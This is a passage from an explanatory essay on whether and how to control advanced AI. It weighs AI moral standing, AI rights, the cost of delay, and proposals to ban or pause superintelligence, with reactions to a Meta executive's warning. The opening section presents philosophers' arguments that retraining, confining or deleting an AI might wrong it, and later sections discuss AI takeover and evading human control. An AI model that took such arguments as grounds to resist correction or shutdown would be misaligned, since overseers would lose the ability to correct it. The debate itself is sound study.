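In 2022, as Chin and colleagues describe, the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged the debate's usual assumption that control is good and losing it is bad. People generally admire self-control, but control over another person can amount to slavery. If an AI system had moral standing, meaning its interests mattered for its own sake, then confining it, rewriting its goals or deleting it might seriously wrong it. Nyholm also thinks wanting complete control over a robot built to resemble a person is at least symbolically troubling, even if the robot has no inner life.

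In 2023 Vacek replied that people should have limited yet considerable control over AI. Quarantine is a rough precedent. Doctors may isolate a traveller with a dangerous infection even though she has done nothing wrong, as long as they keep her comfortable, review her case and release her when the danger has passed. The comparison supports temporary containment better than permanent control. It offers almost no support for retraining, since nobody would accept changing the traveller's values before letting her go.

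Developers might avoid the problem by building systems that want to serve. Vinge thought it would be wonderful to have a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, though he admitted that he might wish to become such a being himself. Contentment doesn't fully answer the objection, because most people would still condemn somebody who raised a child to want only to obey. With a machine, it is less clear who would be wronged, because it had no earlier wishes for its makers to suppress.

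Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral standing, so the strength of this objection is very uncertain. It is a reason to choose the gentler of two equally safe measures, such as storing a retired system instead of deleting it. It is a much weaker reason to release a system that might kill people, who certainly have moral standing.

### Control as a cause of conflict

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights as a way to protect people, whether or not AI systems have moral standing. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would let AI systems trade with people, and both sides would then have more to lose from a conflict.

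Changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Each side originally got 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. If trade added 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would bring 5,500, and neither side would gain by attacking as long as it expected the other to keep the peace. Trade could also build that expectation, because the two sides could begin with small bargains in which neither risked much.

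Allowing AI systems to make contracts and own property would require owners to give up some of their control, because a contract offers little protection to a system that its owner may delete at any time. AI systems with property could also accumulate the resources that proponents of strict control most want to keep from them.

The gains from trade might not last, either. People could still sell their labour to a system that was better at everything, as long as its time was scarce enough that it left some work to them. If it could copy itself cheaply, it might gain more from using the land that feeds a worker than from the worker's labour. The 2,500 from trade would then shrink, and once it fell below 2,000, attacking would again be the better option. Rights therefore look most useful for systems in a middle range, strong enough to threaten people but still in need of what people produce.

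### The cost of delay

Control can also delay benefits. Common Dreams notes that supporters of superintelligence hope it will cure diseases, stop climate change and end scarcity. If they are right, a superintelligence would have saved some of the people who die during the delay.

About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 20 million lives. A delay that halved a 2 per cent risk of the superintelligence killing everyone alive would save 83 million lives on average, so a delay of more than about four years would lose more lives than it saved. If the delay halved a 10 per cent risk, the limit would be about 21 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore support only a limited delay.

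Counting future people changes the answer. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives a civilisation spread across many galaxies could contain, and found that every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all those lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

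He recognised that speed matters much more to those who care mainly about people already alive. A woman of 80 with heart disease has a strong interest in a cure arriving within five years. Telling her that galaxies last a long time doesn't address her concern, although she may also have grandchildren whose lives she wouldn't want to risk. Strict control needn't delay everything. A contained system could still suggest drugs for researchers to test, and many medical advances may not need anything close to superintelligence.

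### Prohibit, slow down or adapt

By late 2026, politicians and researchers were proposing different answers to these limits and costs. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. That same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

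Others want an immediate but temporary halt. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, would stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China, according to Common Dreams. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supports a temporary global pause. Amodei wants the industry to slow down and add safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI much like earlier technologies and rely on resilience.

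| Position | Supporters | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Sanders, Casar, Sobel, Hinton, Bengio | Nobody has to control a system that may be uncontrollable | Somebody may build one anyway |
| Stop training new frontier models for a time | Fithian, McKee-Reid | Society can adapt to the AI it already has | The pause may end before people have learned enough |
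| Slow development and add safeguards | Amodei | Benefits still arrive, only later | Competitors may not slow down |
| Rely on resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | No small group gets control of the technology | A takeover could outpace every response |

A ban must define what it bans. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem applies here too, so no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent. Lawmakers could still set a limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, and accept that it would sometimes catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

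Enforcement is the more serious problem. Vinge predicted that every advance in automation would bring such large economic and military advantages that countries which banned it would only let others get there first. For the same reason, some Americans oppose slowing down while China continues. McKee-Reid replies that China is worried about existential risk too, and The Korea Times reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control. This shared fear makes a deal possible, but each country would still want proof that the other was keeping to it.

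Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and leave society relying on those developers never to fail. They would prefer many organisations to use and study the technology, so that weaknesses are found and no single failure is disastrous. This approach addresses the worry about coups better than the other positions do, but it depends on failures staying small enough for society to learn from them, which people who fear a takeover doubt.

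### Wang's warning and its critics

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. In passages quoted by TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely.

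He was responding to Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. A valid proof would be strong evidence of mathematical skill but much weaker evidence that people will lose control, because a system can prove theorems without having money, access to machines or any aim that requires them.

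Wang is hard to place among the four positions. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but Fithian complained that he didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Wang later pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for most computing power to go towards serving customers instead of self-improving AI. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. This suggests that an appeal for restraint from inside a company may change little unless its rivals are bound as well, though Wang's warning could still be true.

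The reaction crossed party lines. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, said elected officials should do everything they could to stop AI companies handing control to machines, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. In September, President Trump had played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation.

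In a post quoted by Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and blamed the danger on the "technofascists" who own the technology. Her certainty is hard to justify, given how fast AI systems have improved and how many specialists disagree with her. But her fear about the owners doesn't depend on that certainty. Governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance and to manipulate opinion, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop them.
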